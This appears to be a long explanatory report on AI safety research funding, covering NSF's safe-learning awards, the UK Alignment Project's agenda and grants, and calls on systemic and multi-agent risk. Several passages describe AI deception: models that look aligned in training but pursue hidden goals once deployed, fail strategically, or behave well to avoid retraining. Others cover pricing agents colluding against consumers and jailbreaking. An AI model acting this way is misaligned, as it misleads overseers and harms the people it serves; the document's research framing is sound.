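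*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security (2024)* cites NSF's exclusion as an example of a wider split between work on safety and work on malicious attacks. The paper compares this split with the one in nuclear power, where safety and security policies developed separately. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggested in 2023 that the two communities would benefit from working together more.

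The exclusion was hard to apply cleanly. Hanghang Tong and Jingrui He of the University of Illinois won an award for work on graph neural networks, which learn from linked data such as financial transactions. *NetSafe* (Tong and He, 2025) defines safety as "Performance Assurance against Hazards", where the hazards are external disturbances and shifts in the data. One of Tong's examples of a shift is that fraudsters may change their behaviour to get past a detector (Adams, *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks*, 2024). Such fraudsters are adversaries in the ordinary sense, so a researcher could bring some adversaries into scope by treating their behaviour as a shift in the data.

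### Phrases shared with alignment research

Much of the call reads like control engineering, but a few phrases would fit equally well in alignment research. NSF began with AI systems that "rapidly increase in size" and "acquire new capabilities". It wanted developers to prevent undesirable behaviours, including "competently achieving unintended objectives". The shuttle might do this if its designers trained it to minimise the near misses its own sensors record. It could learn to prefer routes where its sensors detect least, and drive them skilfully.

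That phrase covers work on how a system acquires its goals. NSF also invited methods for "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models", which would include interpretability research. It reasoned that inspection might find unexpected behaviour that testing from the outside would miss. Alur and colleagues, for example, say that a model that makes the right prediction for the wrong reason should count as unsafe. Tests alone would not expose such a model.

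Most of NSF's examples are specialised systems in fields such as medicine, finance and transport, but it also included "foundational learning-based systems" that others may later apply in many domains. This brings in general-purpose models.

All this work still had to fit under the four headings. A team could reverse-engineer a model to establish a stated safety property, but exploring a model before knowing what to look for would leave little to write under Rationale. A deeper limit is that assurance starts from a requirement, while alignment researchers also ask whether the requirement captures what people want. If the shuttle's designers write their requirement in terms of recorded near misses, they can collect excellent evidence that the shuttle meets the requirement while it endangers people its sensors never detect. They would discover the mistake only by checking what happens to actual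 pedestrians.

### The awards

NSF made 11 awards in the first round, two more than it had planned, worth a total of $10.9 million. Two of the 11 dealt with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Most of the others dealt with robots, vehicles and other systems that act in the physical world. None of NSF's summaries mentions criminal justice, although the agency had named it as a possible domain and it had featured prominently in the fairness programme.

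Researchers at the University of Virginia set out to test existing software for autonomous vehicles with rare but realistic scenarios that might make it fail, and to improve the software after each failure so that it would not recur. The team calls the scenarios "adversarial", but the team itself acts as the adversary to find weaknesses, so the project fits the call despite the fourth exclusion.

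A Princeton team planned to build a supervisor that continuously monitors an autonomous robot, such as a self-driving car or a home robot, after deployment and intervenes when necessary. With this approach, the robot's main controller does not have to be right every time, but someone still has to show that the supervisor is reliable.

Harvard researchers proposed mathematically rigorous ways of deploying generative AI of the kind behind ChatGPT, with checks, fail-safes and theoretical assurances that a system will not stray from its intended behaviour. The project's title refers to safety in both the "Near and Long Term", and its aim is close to the usual description of alignment. NSF's summary of the other generative AI project, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and the University of Illinois, goes further and lists aligning AI with human values and societal norms among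 the benefits, along with preventing discrimination and reducing unexpected failures.

Records of the second round are scattered. The University of Illinois project on graph neural networks received $800,000 in September 2024, the maximum for a smaller award. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* reports a grant of $1,499,417, just under the limit for a larger award. The team wants to use human demonstrations to teach safe behaviour to robots that help older people stay in their homes. A Purdue project covers testing, debugging and repairing autonomous vehicles in traffic where a collision is imminent, according to *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles*, an entry on CPS-VO, a website for researchers in computer-controlled physical systems.

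The programme for the February 2025 workshop gives a rough idea of the rest. The ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, a page from the University of Pennsylvania centre that hosted it, lists short talks by 21 grantees. Nine of the talks match none of the 2023 awards, so they probably came from the second round. One was on high-confidence guarantees when a system learns its reward, the signal that defines its goal. Another was on aligning an agent's norms with those of humans. *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems* (Lindemann, 2025) covered networks of learning agents that might work in warehouses or help after an earthquake. The phrases about unintended objectives and foundational systems therefore did describe some of the funded work, though physical systems still dominated.

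The abstract of a Georgia Tech project, in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, repeats NSF's sentence about fixed test sets almost word for word, and the project's stated goal also comes from the call. The team plans to combine controllers that rely on a model of the system with controllers that learn without one. This is good evidence that applicants described their work in NSF's terms, but weaker evidence that the call changed the work itself.

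### The problem of general-purpose language models

Critics can object that nobody can write an end-to-end requirement for a general-purpose language model. The shuttle has one job, a limited range of conditions and a clear test of failure. A chatbot may have to debug a program, comfort a widow and explain a blood test. Its developers can't list every situation it will be used in, and reasonable people may disagree about whether an answer did harm.

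NSF partly addressed this in the call by accepting safety plans with either an empirical or a mathematical basis, so researchers did not have to prove a theorem about every possible conversation. For example, a hospital could require that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers from an assistant for nurses recommend more than the maximum dose of a drug. The team could then generate thousands of realistic questions, including confusing and incomplete ones, and check the answers against the hospital's dosage tables.

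This reply deals with the difficulty of proof, but saying what to prove is still difficult. NSF insisted that a team must specify its end-to-end guarantees clearly and precisely, "whatever the setting". The dosage limit is precise because it covers only a small part of what the assistant does. Adding more limits helps less than one might hope. If a team lists 100 kinds of harmful answer and shows that each occurs at a rate below 1 in 1,000, it has shown only that their combined rate is below 10 per cent, and it has shown nothing about kinds that aren't on the list.

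Alur and colleagues largely support the objection. They describe safety for chatbots as important but less well defined than safety for robots, and dependent on context. Workshop participants agreed that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one place and a catastrophe in another. Alur and colleagues also report that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, and that strong mathematical bounds on the behaviour of language models are hard to achieve in practice.

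Other assessments also describe safety as hard to prove. Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE AI Research Agenda* (2024) states that researchers could guarantee simple properties of AI systems, but that complex safety properties remained "out of reach". Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted* reports that researchers at DARPA, the US military's research agency, said tools for formally verifying neural networks had worked only in narrow scenarios and did not scale to large general-purpose models.

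The exclusion of adversaries is also a problem for language models, because some users deliberately write prompts to get past a model's safeguards, a practice called jailbreaking. Random tests on ordinary questions do not measure how the model responds to such prompts, and the fourth exclusion put projects on defending against them out of scope. The workshop, however, covered adversaries. Its organisers gave attacks and defences one of the four working groups, and Alur and colleagues treat safety with respect to adversaries as one of three main types, alongside safety with respect to a system's states and to people. The ASSET Center had announced that the meeting would discuss wider themes in AI safety "to broaden the scope" of the programme.

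Useful requirements are still possible despite this objection, because they can apply to the system around the model. Suppose an assistant makes payments through ordinary software that blocks any payment above $100 until a person confirms it. Engineers can check that software thoroughly without understanding the model, and the limit holds however strange the model's reasoning becomes, provided the model has no other way to pay. Alur and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which designers build a model into a larger pipeline that isolates the harm it can do. *Human–AI Safety (2024)* proposes combining control engineers' methods for assuring safety with generative AI's richer models of human behaviour, so that a system can anticipate and avoid hazards when dealing with people.

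Limits on actions work best where harm depends on a specific action that someone can block. They do much less to prevent bad advice, since the harm comes from words that the assistant is supposed to produce. For such cases, Alur and colleagues list writing requirements as a research problem. They ask, for example, how a formal language could combine absolute rules with statistical ones, or capture whether people feel safe. Applicants to NSF in 2023 had to state a precise requirement. That was reasonable for a shuttle, but a team working on a general-purpose chatbot would have had to solve part of this research problem before it could apply for funding to study it.

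## Safety as alignment of advanced systems: the Alignment Project

NSF's applicants in 2023 had to know what "safe" meant for their system before they applied. The Alignment Project funds research on an earlier problem, which is how to ensure that AI systems far more capable than today's do what people intend, and how to tell whether they do. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. Founding partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences and the AI developer Anthropic. The fund offered most projects £50,000 to £1 million, and Amazon Web Services contributed computing time.

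### The case for starting with future systems

Most AI companies try to make their language models safe by training them to follow human preferences. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. A traveller can check a model's train itinerary, but few people could check its design for a new biological experiment. According to UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a chapter of the fund's research agenda, developers of larger models will probably need other AI systems to help them judge the answers. If that oversight failed, a powerful model could cause harm without obvious warning signs.

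The AI Security Institute considers current methods "likely insufficient" for future systems. It also cites signs from small-scale experiments that advanced AI could act unpredictably or undermine the objectives people set for it. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the institute's alignment team, which ran the fund, described the danger as systems that autonomously pursue a course of action that could do egregious harm, outside human control. The team wrote that no known technical safeguard is reliable beyond artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

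This argument rests on the premise that good behaviour on tasks people can check is poor evidence about behaviour on tasks they can't, which is a weaker claim than that future systems will turn against people. If the premise is right, developers can't wait for a failure and then fix it, because they might not notice the failure or be able to reverse it. The drawback of starting early is that researchers have to experiment on stand-ins for future systems. The alignment team acknowledged that an experiment on today's models must somehow yield evidence about what would work on later ones.

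### Two questions and an agenda for outsiders

The call sets out two questions. The first, which is the control half of the call, is how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten "our collective security", even when the systems attempt them. The second is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

The AI Security Institute divided its agenda by academic discipline and ordered the chapters roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the range of disciplines as computational complexity theory, economics and game theory, cognitive science, and information theory and cryptography. The institute advised readers to go straight to their own field rather than read the agenda from start to finish. It wanted applicants who might never have thought about alignment, and a learning theorist is more likely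 to recognise a problem in learning theory than one labelled "deception".

To find such problems, the alignment team first sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and marks the steps that nobody can yet justify. The team then tries to restate each gap as a well-defined problem in an existing field and to fund experts in that field who do not yet work on alignment.

The team's main example is debate, a way of training AI systems to argue over a question under rules meant to make honesty the winning strategy. As UK AISI explained, a developer who relies on debate has to defend four claims:

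1. Training has taught the systems to play the game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
3. The systems will behave in much the same way after deployment.
4. Giving correct answers most of the time is enough for safety.

Learning theorists can study whether training leads to good play in debate and whether the resulting behaviour lasts. Complexity theorists can study whether the game rewards correct answers, because a dishonest debater may be able to quickly construct an argument that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute. The team said that, because of this problem, theory predicts that debate will not lead even to approximate honesty. Cognitive scientists can study a further weakness, that human judges may be systematically wrong about certain topics.

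Most of these problems do not depend on one another, so many people can work on them at once. The team thought existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment. The risk is that someone proves an elegant theorem about debate but debate never works in practice. One commenter on the post did not expect debate to succeed but thought many of the subproblems would be useful anyway.

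### From curve fitting to deception

A problem in learning theory can become an alignment problem in a few steps. Suppose a program learns from three examples, in which the inputs 0, 1 and 2 give the outputs 0, 1 and 2. The rule *f*(*x*) = *x* fits them, but so does every rule of the form

*g*(*x*) = *x* + *c* · *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2),

because the added term is zero at all three points. At *x* = 3 the first rule gives 3 and the second gives 3 + 6*c*, which could be any number, depending on *c*. The examples can't determine which rule the program learns. That depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to settle on some rules rather than others that fit equally well. In a neural network, the bias comes from design choices such as the architecture, the order of the training data and the optimiser, which is the procedure that adjusts the network during training.

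Suppose a laboratory trains an assistant to write up experiments, and a supervisor scores each report. The rules "report what happened" and "report what the supervisor will believe" earn the same scores as long as the supervisor can check every experiment. When the assistant moves on to experiments that are too complex to check, the two rules can lead to different reports, and the earlier scores don't show which rule it learned. In the worst case that *Learning Theory* describes, a model behaves in training exactly as an aligned one would and pursues harmful goals once deployed.

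Among the problems the institute wanted to fund was which design choices make a model helpful rather than deceptive, a question that developed from theorists' work on which rule a network will learn. It also listed the questions of whether researchers can put an upper limit on how fast a model forgets safety constraints during further training, and whether some measurable statistic would reveal an objective that a model is concealing.

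Learning theory also raises a problem about failure rates, because it typically guarantees only that a system behaves honestly in a share 1 − ε of cases, where ε is small. Suppose ε is 1 in 1,000 and the system makes a million decisions, of which 100 could each cause a disaster. If the system fails at random at the maximum permitted rate, the expected number of failures among those 100 decisions is 0.1. But a system that could choose when to fail might fail in all 100 and behave perfectly the rest of the time. Its overall failure rate would be 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the rate the guarantee allows.

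The alignment team pointed out that standard learning theory treats failures as random, while in the worst case for safety, an advanced model controls its failures strategically. This differs from the NSF call. About 3,000 random crossings could establish the campus shuttle's failure rate because a shuttle does not choose where it fails.

### From a biased adviser to an honest one

Economists have long studied how much an adviser with its own interests will reveal to a decision-maker. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, another chapter of the agenda, UK AISI suggested applying this work to misaligned AI. One starting point is a 2011 model by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, in which a sender tries to manipulate a receiver by choosing what information to provide.

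Suppose an AI system reviews software updates for an engineer, and 60 of every 100 updates are safe. Each safe update she installs gains the company one unit, and each unsafe one loses it four. An update is worth installing only if it has at least an 80 per cent chance of being safe, so without advice she would install none. An honest reviewer would recommend the 60 safe updates. However, training has left this reviewer with a slightly different aim, to get as many updates installed as possible.

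The system does best by recommending all 60 safe updates and 15 unsafe ones. Exactly 80 per cent of its recommendations are then safe, so the engineer loses nothing by following them, even if she knows how the system picks them. But the 15 unsafe updates lose her 60 units, which cancels the entire gain from the safe ones and makes the advice worthless to her.

The company can improve matters by changing the rules, for example by refusing to install anything unless at least 95 per cent of the system's recommendations are safe. The system can then include only three unsafe updates, since a fourth would lower the safe share to 60 out of 64, or about 94 per cent.

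| Per 100 updates | Honest reviewer | Misaligned reviewer, 80% rule | Misaligned reviewer, 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe updates installed | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Unsafe updates installed | 0 | 15 | 3 |
| Net gain to the company | 60 | 0 | 48 |

The stricter rule has to be binding, because an engineer who received recommendations that were 90 per cent safe would gain by accepting them anyway. Economists call the design of such rules mechanism design. The rule doesn't change the system's aim, but it makes the system's best strategy much closer to honest.

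The institute noted that AI complicates the economists' version in at least one important way. Developers can respond to what the adviser has done by changing its aims through further training. A system that knows this may act to avoid the change, for example by recommending only safe updates while its developers are still training it. The engineer would then be wrong about how the system picks updates, and the calculation above would no longer protect her. The alignment question is therefore how to make honesty the best strategy for a system that knows its developers can retrain it.

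The institute drew a similar problem from the economics of employment. In 2015 Gabriel Carroll showed that if an employer does not know everything an employee could do, the best contract pays the employee a fixed share of the output. That result assumes no available action, such as sabotage, could severely harm the employer. The institute did not want to assume this about AI, so it asked for the best mechanism for cases where reducing the risk of harm also makes the system less useful.

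### The first round

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101, and 60 won funding. The funded projects came from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

About seven in eight applicants were rejected on the basis of a short outline, whereas six in ten of those shortlisted received funding. The outlines went to the AI Security Institute's own research sponsors, and the independent panel saw only the shortlisted proposals. The institute's guidance also allowed just one week between the deadline for outlines and the first decisions. The institute's staff therefore made most of the decisions about what counted as relevant.

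By February 2026, when the institute announced the awards, new partners had raised the total from £15 million to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the new total. The 60 projects average £450,000 each, and at that average the original £15 million would have funded 33.

One of the grants went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. Part of the project tracks where web data comes from and how trustworthy it is, so that a model can separate fact from opinion and is less likely to pick up undesirable behaviour from human writing. The other part has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language, which should let people follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. A checker with few goals has less reason to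 deceive, so this approach fairly directly answers the call's question about systems that do not attempt harmful actions.

The award is also a little awkward, because Bengio is one of the fund's expert advisers. The AI Security Institute says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, and it promised applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. The alignment team had already named Scientist AI as one of several research programmes that shared its focus on honesty.

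The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT won a grant with colleagues to apply mechanism design and information design, the study of who should learn what, to alignment and control. They plan to model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs this creates. They will also study "memory design", which uses developers' ability to build systems that forget. For example, a company that wants to buy a secret formula has to inspect it first, but its expert can't unlearn the formula if the sale falls through. An AI expert could avoid this problem if it reliably deleted what it had read. Economists have had little reason to study such arrangements because people can't forget on command.

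This grant is a good example of the institute's recruitment strategy. The institute's agenda cites Bergemann and Morris's earlier papers as sources of tools for alignment, and the two economists then won funding to apply those tools to AI.

Theorists at Stanford also received awards. Benjamin Van Roy plans a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. John Duchi leads a project on what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.

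### Objections and replies

Sceptics can object that the call rests on a speculative threat. Nobody can test a safeguard on a system that does not exist, and mathematicians asked to imagine such a system may produce theorems that do little for safety. Buck Shlegeris, who advises the fund and runs the research organisation Redwood Research, argues that technical research can clarify how severe the risks are as well as reduce them. If so, doubt about the threat is a reason to study it. This argument is persuasive as long as projects can also produce reassuring results. Van Roy's project could do so, for example, if the model showed that catastrophic misalignment arises only under unusual conditions.

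Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, another adviser, concedes part of the objection. He says that the goals of alignment may be simple to state, but that making them concrete will take much research. An NSF reviewer could have asked him what result would count as failure. Many of these projects have no clear answer yet, and supporters of the fund would say that finding one is part of the work.

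The call also leaves little room for harms AI already causes. A bail algorithm with unequal error rates harms the defendants it wrongly flags, but it hardly threatens collective security. In its answers to applicants, the AI Security Institute welcomed non-technical proposals that fitted its priorities, and it accepted work on privacy or computer security if the applicant linked it to AI safety and security risks. The agenda also mentions ordinary failures such as flattery and leaks of private information. Researchers who study discrimination would still have to recast their subject to meet the condition.

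A better reply is that one call does not have to cover everything. UK AISI's systemic grants had already funded 20 projects on risks to society, and its Challenge Fund offered up to £200,000 per project for work on problems such as AI misuse and attempts to bypass a system's safeguards. But researchers who wanted an alternative in the summer of 2025 had very little time. The systemic grants were closed, and a notice on the government website Contracts Finder (2025) gives the Challenge Fund's closing date as 1 August, two days after the Alignment Project opened.

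Critics may be most uneasy about the companies, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all sell the kind of AI that the research is supposed to make safe and may benefit from the results. Recipients own what they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a royalty-free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. Restrictions on publication depend on the funder and the project, and the institute warned that projects with venture capital might face extra limits on sensitive information.

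OpenAI replied that its money did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, but paid for more projects that reviewers had already vetted. The dates support this, since OpenAI announced its grant on 19 February 2026 (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, 2026), months after the institute had shortlisted proposals. The reply does not cover Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which backed the fund from the start and, like every funder, could score applications by their own criteria.

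OpenAI also argued that outside researchers should develop ideas that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working. This fits the agenda's emphasis on theory. Several people behind the fund have since criticised AI companies for neglecting such work. In Resolution's launch announcement, they wrote that most safety research at the companies had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. If they are right, the fund paid largely for research that its corporate backers were not doing themselves. The companies could still benefit from that research, but the agenda does not appear to copy their own plans.

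### What followed the first round

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute said that applications for the next round would open in the summer. By August it said on its website, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it still expected to offer further academic grants.

One likely factor is that some of the people who ran the fund had left. In June, members of the institute's alignment team and researchers from Timaeus, an organisation that works on alignment theory, founded a non-profit called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). They soon renamed it Resolution. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist. They chose not to join an AI company, partly because, if they found that alignment is very hard, they would need to be free to say so loudly.

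In July Resolution announced a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which had helped fund NSF's 2023 call. Its chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). That is about £120 million, more than four times what the Alignment Project raised. Of the grant, $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing the organisation needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

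In October 2026 the British government also announced an extra £120 million for the institute's testing and research, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) lists no grant scheme for alignment among the measures, although the institute could presumably use part of its new budget for one.

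No similar public call seems to have replaced the Alignment Project by early December 2026. Resolution comes closest in subject and staff, but it will do most of its research in-house and has only a small budget for outside grants. Coefficient Giving confirmed its grant six weeks after the first conversation, without an open competition. Resolution also does not plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring, whereas the Alignment Project welcomed people just beginning to explore the subject.

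## Safety beyond the single model: calls about society and about many interacting agents

A model that does exactly what its developers intend can still cause harm. Hospitals may come to depend on it and then lose access during an outage, or it may interact with other companies' models that serve conflicting interests. Two calls address these risks. The UK AI Safety Institute opened the Systemic AI Safety Grants in October 2024 with help from two public research funders, using no private money. Schmidt Sciences and four partners opened Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World in June 2026.

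### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

The AI Safety Institute used misinformation to show how systemic safety differs from work on the model itself. Research on fine-tuning a model (training it further) to make its answers more factual was out of scope, but a project on how to build trust in legitimate digital content, "even where AI outputs are often unreliable", was in scope.

The distinction makes sense where someone wants to deceive. Suppose a fake photograph of a flooded power station spreads during a storm. More factual chatbots would not prevent this, because the forger wants a false picture and can choose another model. But if newspapers digitally signed their genuine photographs, readers could check a picture whatever software produced it. The case is weaker for honest mistakes, since a patient who gets the wrong drug dose from a chatbot needs a more accurate chatbot.

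The AI Security Institute's main job was testing models, and it wanted the grants to complement those tests. For example, a test can show whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Systemic research, the institute explained at the launch, examines how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to such an attack and how to protect it, perhaps using AI.

This approach draws on two older fields: sociotechnical research, which studies how AI affects people and society, and safety science, a part of engineering that studies how to make whole systems safer. If a hospital's triage software ranked a heart attack as non-urgent, a safety scientist would look at staffing, alarms and rules as well as the software.

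For the systemic grants, the institute expected more of the economy to adopt AI, and models to increasingly act on their users' behalf and interact with one another. It asked for work on risks over the next two to five years and was less interested in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer to arrive. The Alignment Project, which it launched nine months later, has nearly the opposite emphasis.

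### What the systemic grants paid for

The government set aside £8.5 million for the programme, including £4 million for a first phase of about 20 projects, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. Over 150 outside reviewers cut more than 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the AI Security Institute chose 20 for grants of up to £200,000, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*.

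Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham won a grant to develop ways of investigating AI safety incidents and learning from them. Aviation has had accident investigators for decades, but AI has no real equivalent. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed to study AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents and how to reduce the risk of public disorder. Their proposal is close to the funding institute's example of work in scope.

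A team at Coventry University addressed the risks of developing self-driving cars with synthetic data, which an AI system generates in place of real recordings. Such a risk can be called systemic partly because several manufacturers could train their cars on similar data. A gap in the data, such as too few cyclists at night, could then cause many makes of car to fail in the same way.

The institute did not apply its distinction strictly. It also funded *AI and Hard Choices*, an Oxford project led by the roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang. Chang has argued that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. The institute's summary of the awards includes improving AI decision theory so that systems make "safer and more aligned choices", which sounds much more like changing the model than protecting society from it.

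At least three of the 20 projects were about interacting AI agents. They covered agents in competitive and cooperative games, agents in telecoms networks, and the cooperative behaviour of groups of agents. The institute had warned applicants that AI tools in finance could worsen collusion "potentially even without human intent". The 2026 call is devoted to such problems.

### Why aligned agents can still do harm

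The host and co-funders of the 2026 call are an unusual mix of two charities (Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation), an AI developer (Google DeepMind), Google's philanthropic arm (Google.org), and a British public body that backs high-risk research (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, or ARIA). They asked how to ensure safety when different parties, which they call "principals", build and deploy millions of interacting agents. A company that runs a team of its own agents is one principal, so the call is not mainly about such teams.

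The Cooperative AI Foundation contributed to the thinking behind the call through a long report by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025). *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes three ways a group of agents can go wrong. Agents with the same goal can fail to work together (miscoordination), agents with different goals can fail to cooperate (conflict), and agents can cooperate when people need them to compete (collusion).

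Any of these can happen even when AI systems are aligned with their owners. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This suits the user, but if everyone has such an assistant, nobody can get a table and the restaurants stand half empty.

Testing models one at a time can also miss dangers. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to produce vulnerable computer code with a capable model that had strict safeguards and a weaker one that had few. Each model alone succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. By giving each model the parts of the task that it could and would do, the researchers raised the success rate to 43 per cent.

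### Two ferries and their pricing agents

Collusion is the clearest case, because the agents can serve their owners perfectly. Suppose two companies run identical ferries across a bay. It costs them £4 to carry each passenger, and every morning each company's AI agent sets a fare of £6 or £10. Passengers take the cheaper boat and split evenly if the fares are equal. Each day, 200 people want to cross at £6, but only 120 at £10. The table shows the daily profits, with company A's first.

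| | B charges £6 | B charges £10 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges £6 | £200, £200 | £400, £0 |
| A charges £10 | £0, £400 | £360, £360 |

If the agents set fares only once, both would charge £6, because £6 earns more whatever the other agent does. But they set fares every day. Suppose each agent charges £10 until the other undercuts it and then charges £6 for ever. An agent that undercuts gains £40 that day and loses £160 on every later day. Let δ be the value it places on £1 of tomorrow's profit, compared with £1 today. It does at least as well by staying at £10 if

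360/(1 − δ) ≥ 400 + 200δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.2. An agent has to be extremely short-sighted to value tomorrow's pound at less than 20p, so the fare is likely to stay at £10.

The companies together earn £320 a day more than they would at £6. The 120 people who still travel pay £4 more each, or £480 in total. If demand falls steadily as the fare rises, the 80 who stay at home lose an average of £2 of benefit each, or £160 in total. Passengers therefore lose £640, twice what the companies gain.

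Inspecting either agent alone would show that it pursues its owner's profit, as it should. Aligning it more closely with its owner's goals would not lower the fare. The agents don't need a secret agreement to keep the fare high, since each can see what the other charges.

### What experiments with pricing agents show

Something similar seems to have happened at German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a study that found adoption raised profit margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. Those algorithms were much simpler than today's language models.

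Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that language models can reach high prices without being told to collude. They told each agent in everyday language to maximise its firm's long-term profit. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and nobody told them that their competitor was a computer. The agents quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level. In an August 2026 update, the researchers reported that the result also held for a newer model, GPT-5.2.

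Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices and profits. When the instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, the firms earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. When they instead mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents kept prices up. They rewound a simulation, replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let the simulation continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that reasoning about avoiding price wars helps keep prices up, much as in the ferry example.

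Changing how pricing agents are set up can stop them from keeping prices high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical goods in a market where the cheaper seller gets every sale. Some agents set a price every round after seeing a detailed record of recent rounds, including the rival's prices. These agents could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Other agents saw only a summary of their own past profits and periodically chose a range of prices, with a probability for each. When these agents competed with one another, prices moved towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that regulators who audit only the model and its instructions will miss part of what causes high prices.

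Differences between agents can also break up a high-price arrangement. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an impatient agent has more to gain from undercutting a patient one. For instance, if one ferry company's agent valued a pound tomorrow at only 10p today, it would charge £6 and the arrangement would collapse. Real markets contain many kinds of agent, so experiments with identical ones may overstate the danger of collusion.

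In the ferry example the owners benefit and outsiders are harmed, but agents can also produce results that are bad for their own users. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents choose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. This is a less pure case than the ferries because each agent on the crowded road served its own user badly. Any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching, though its choice was bad only because the others had made the same one.

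One possible remedy is to let a single agent act for everyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such a coordinator with teams in which each agent served a different user. The coordinator got better results for the group in every setting. As a personal assistant, for example, it fulfilled one kind of user request about twice as often as the teams. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode one another or made things up.

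But rival companies will rarely let a shared agent make their decisions, and sometimes they should not. For example, a coordinator that set fares for both ferries would be a cartel and would charge £10.

### Patchwork intelligence and contracts between agents

The other two papers behind the call come from Google DeepMind and ARIA. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observe that most safety research assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive as one system, which its developer can test before release. They argue that it might instead emerge from many narrower agents that trade skills. A leading general model costs too much for most everyday tasks, so businesses have reason to buy cheaper specialists and connect them. For example, to produce a report that none of them could produce alone, one agent might find company filings, a second extract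 the figures, a third analyse them and a fourth write the text.

If a network like this became able to do anything a person can, no developer would have built it as a single product, and people might not realise what had happened. Tomašev and colleagues call this "patchwork AGI" and propose making it safer by regulating the market where the agents trade. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner and would put down a deposit that it would lose for malicious behaviour. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity surged, and monitors would search the records for signs of price fixing.

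The weak point is the market's boundary. A market sealed off from the outside world would be safer but of little use, and harm can spread through every connection to the outside. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also doubt that people could check every important decision, because the agents might produce too many. Patchwork AGI remains speculative, but the case for the call does not depend on it, because the ferry agents need no general intelligence to overcharge passengers.

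ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) is more hopeful. It describes agents that would make it so cheap to find someone to deal with, agree terms and enforce them that people could strike bargains nobody would bother with today. A delivery van's agent could pay residents' agents a few pence for the pollution it brings into their street. A lender's agent could read a customer's financial history and then prove that it had deleted the data. Cryptography and secure hardware would enforce such contracts, so people would not have to conduct their affairs through one powerful platform.

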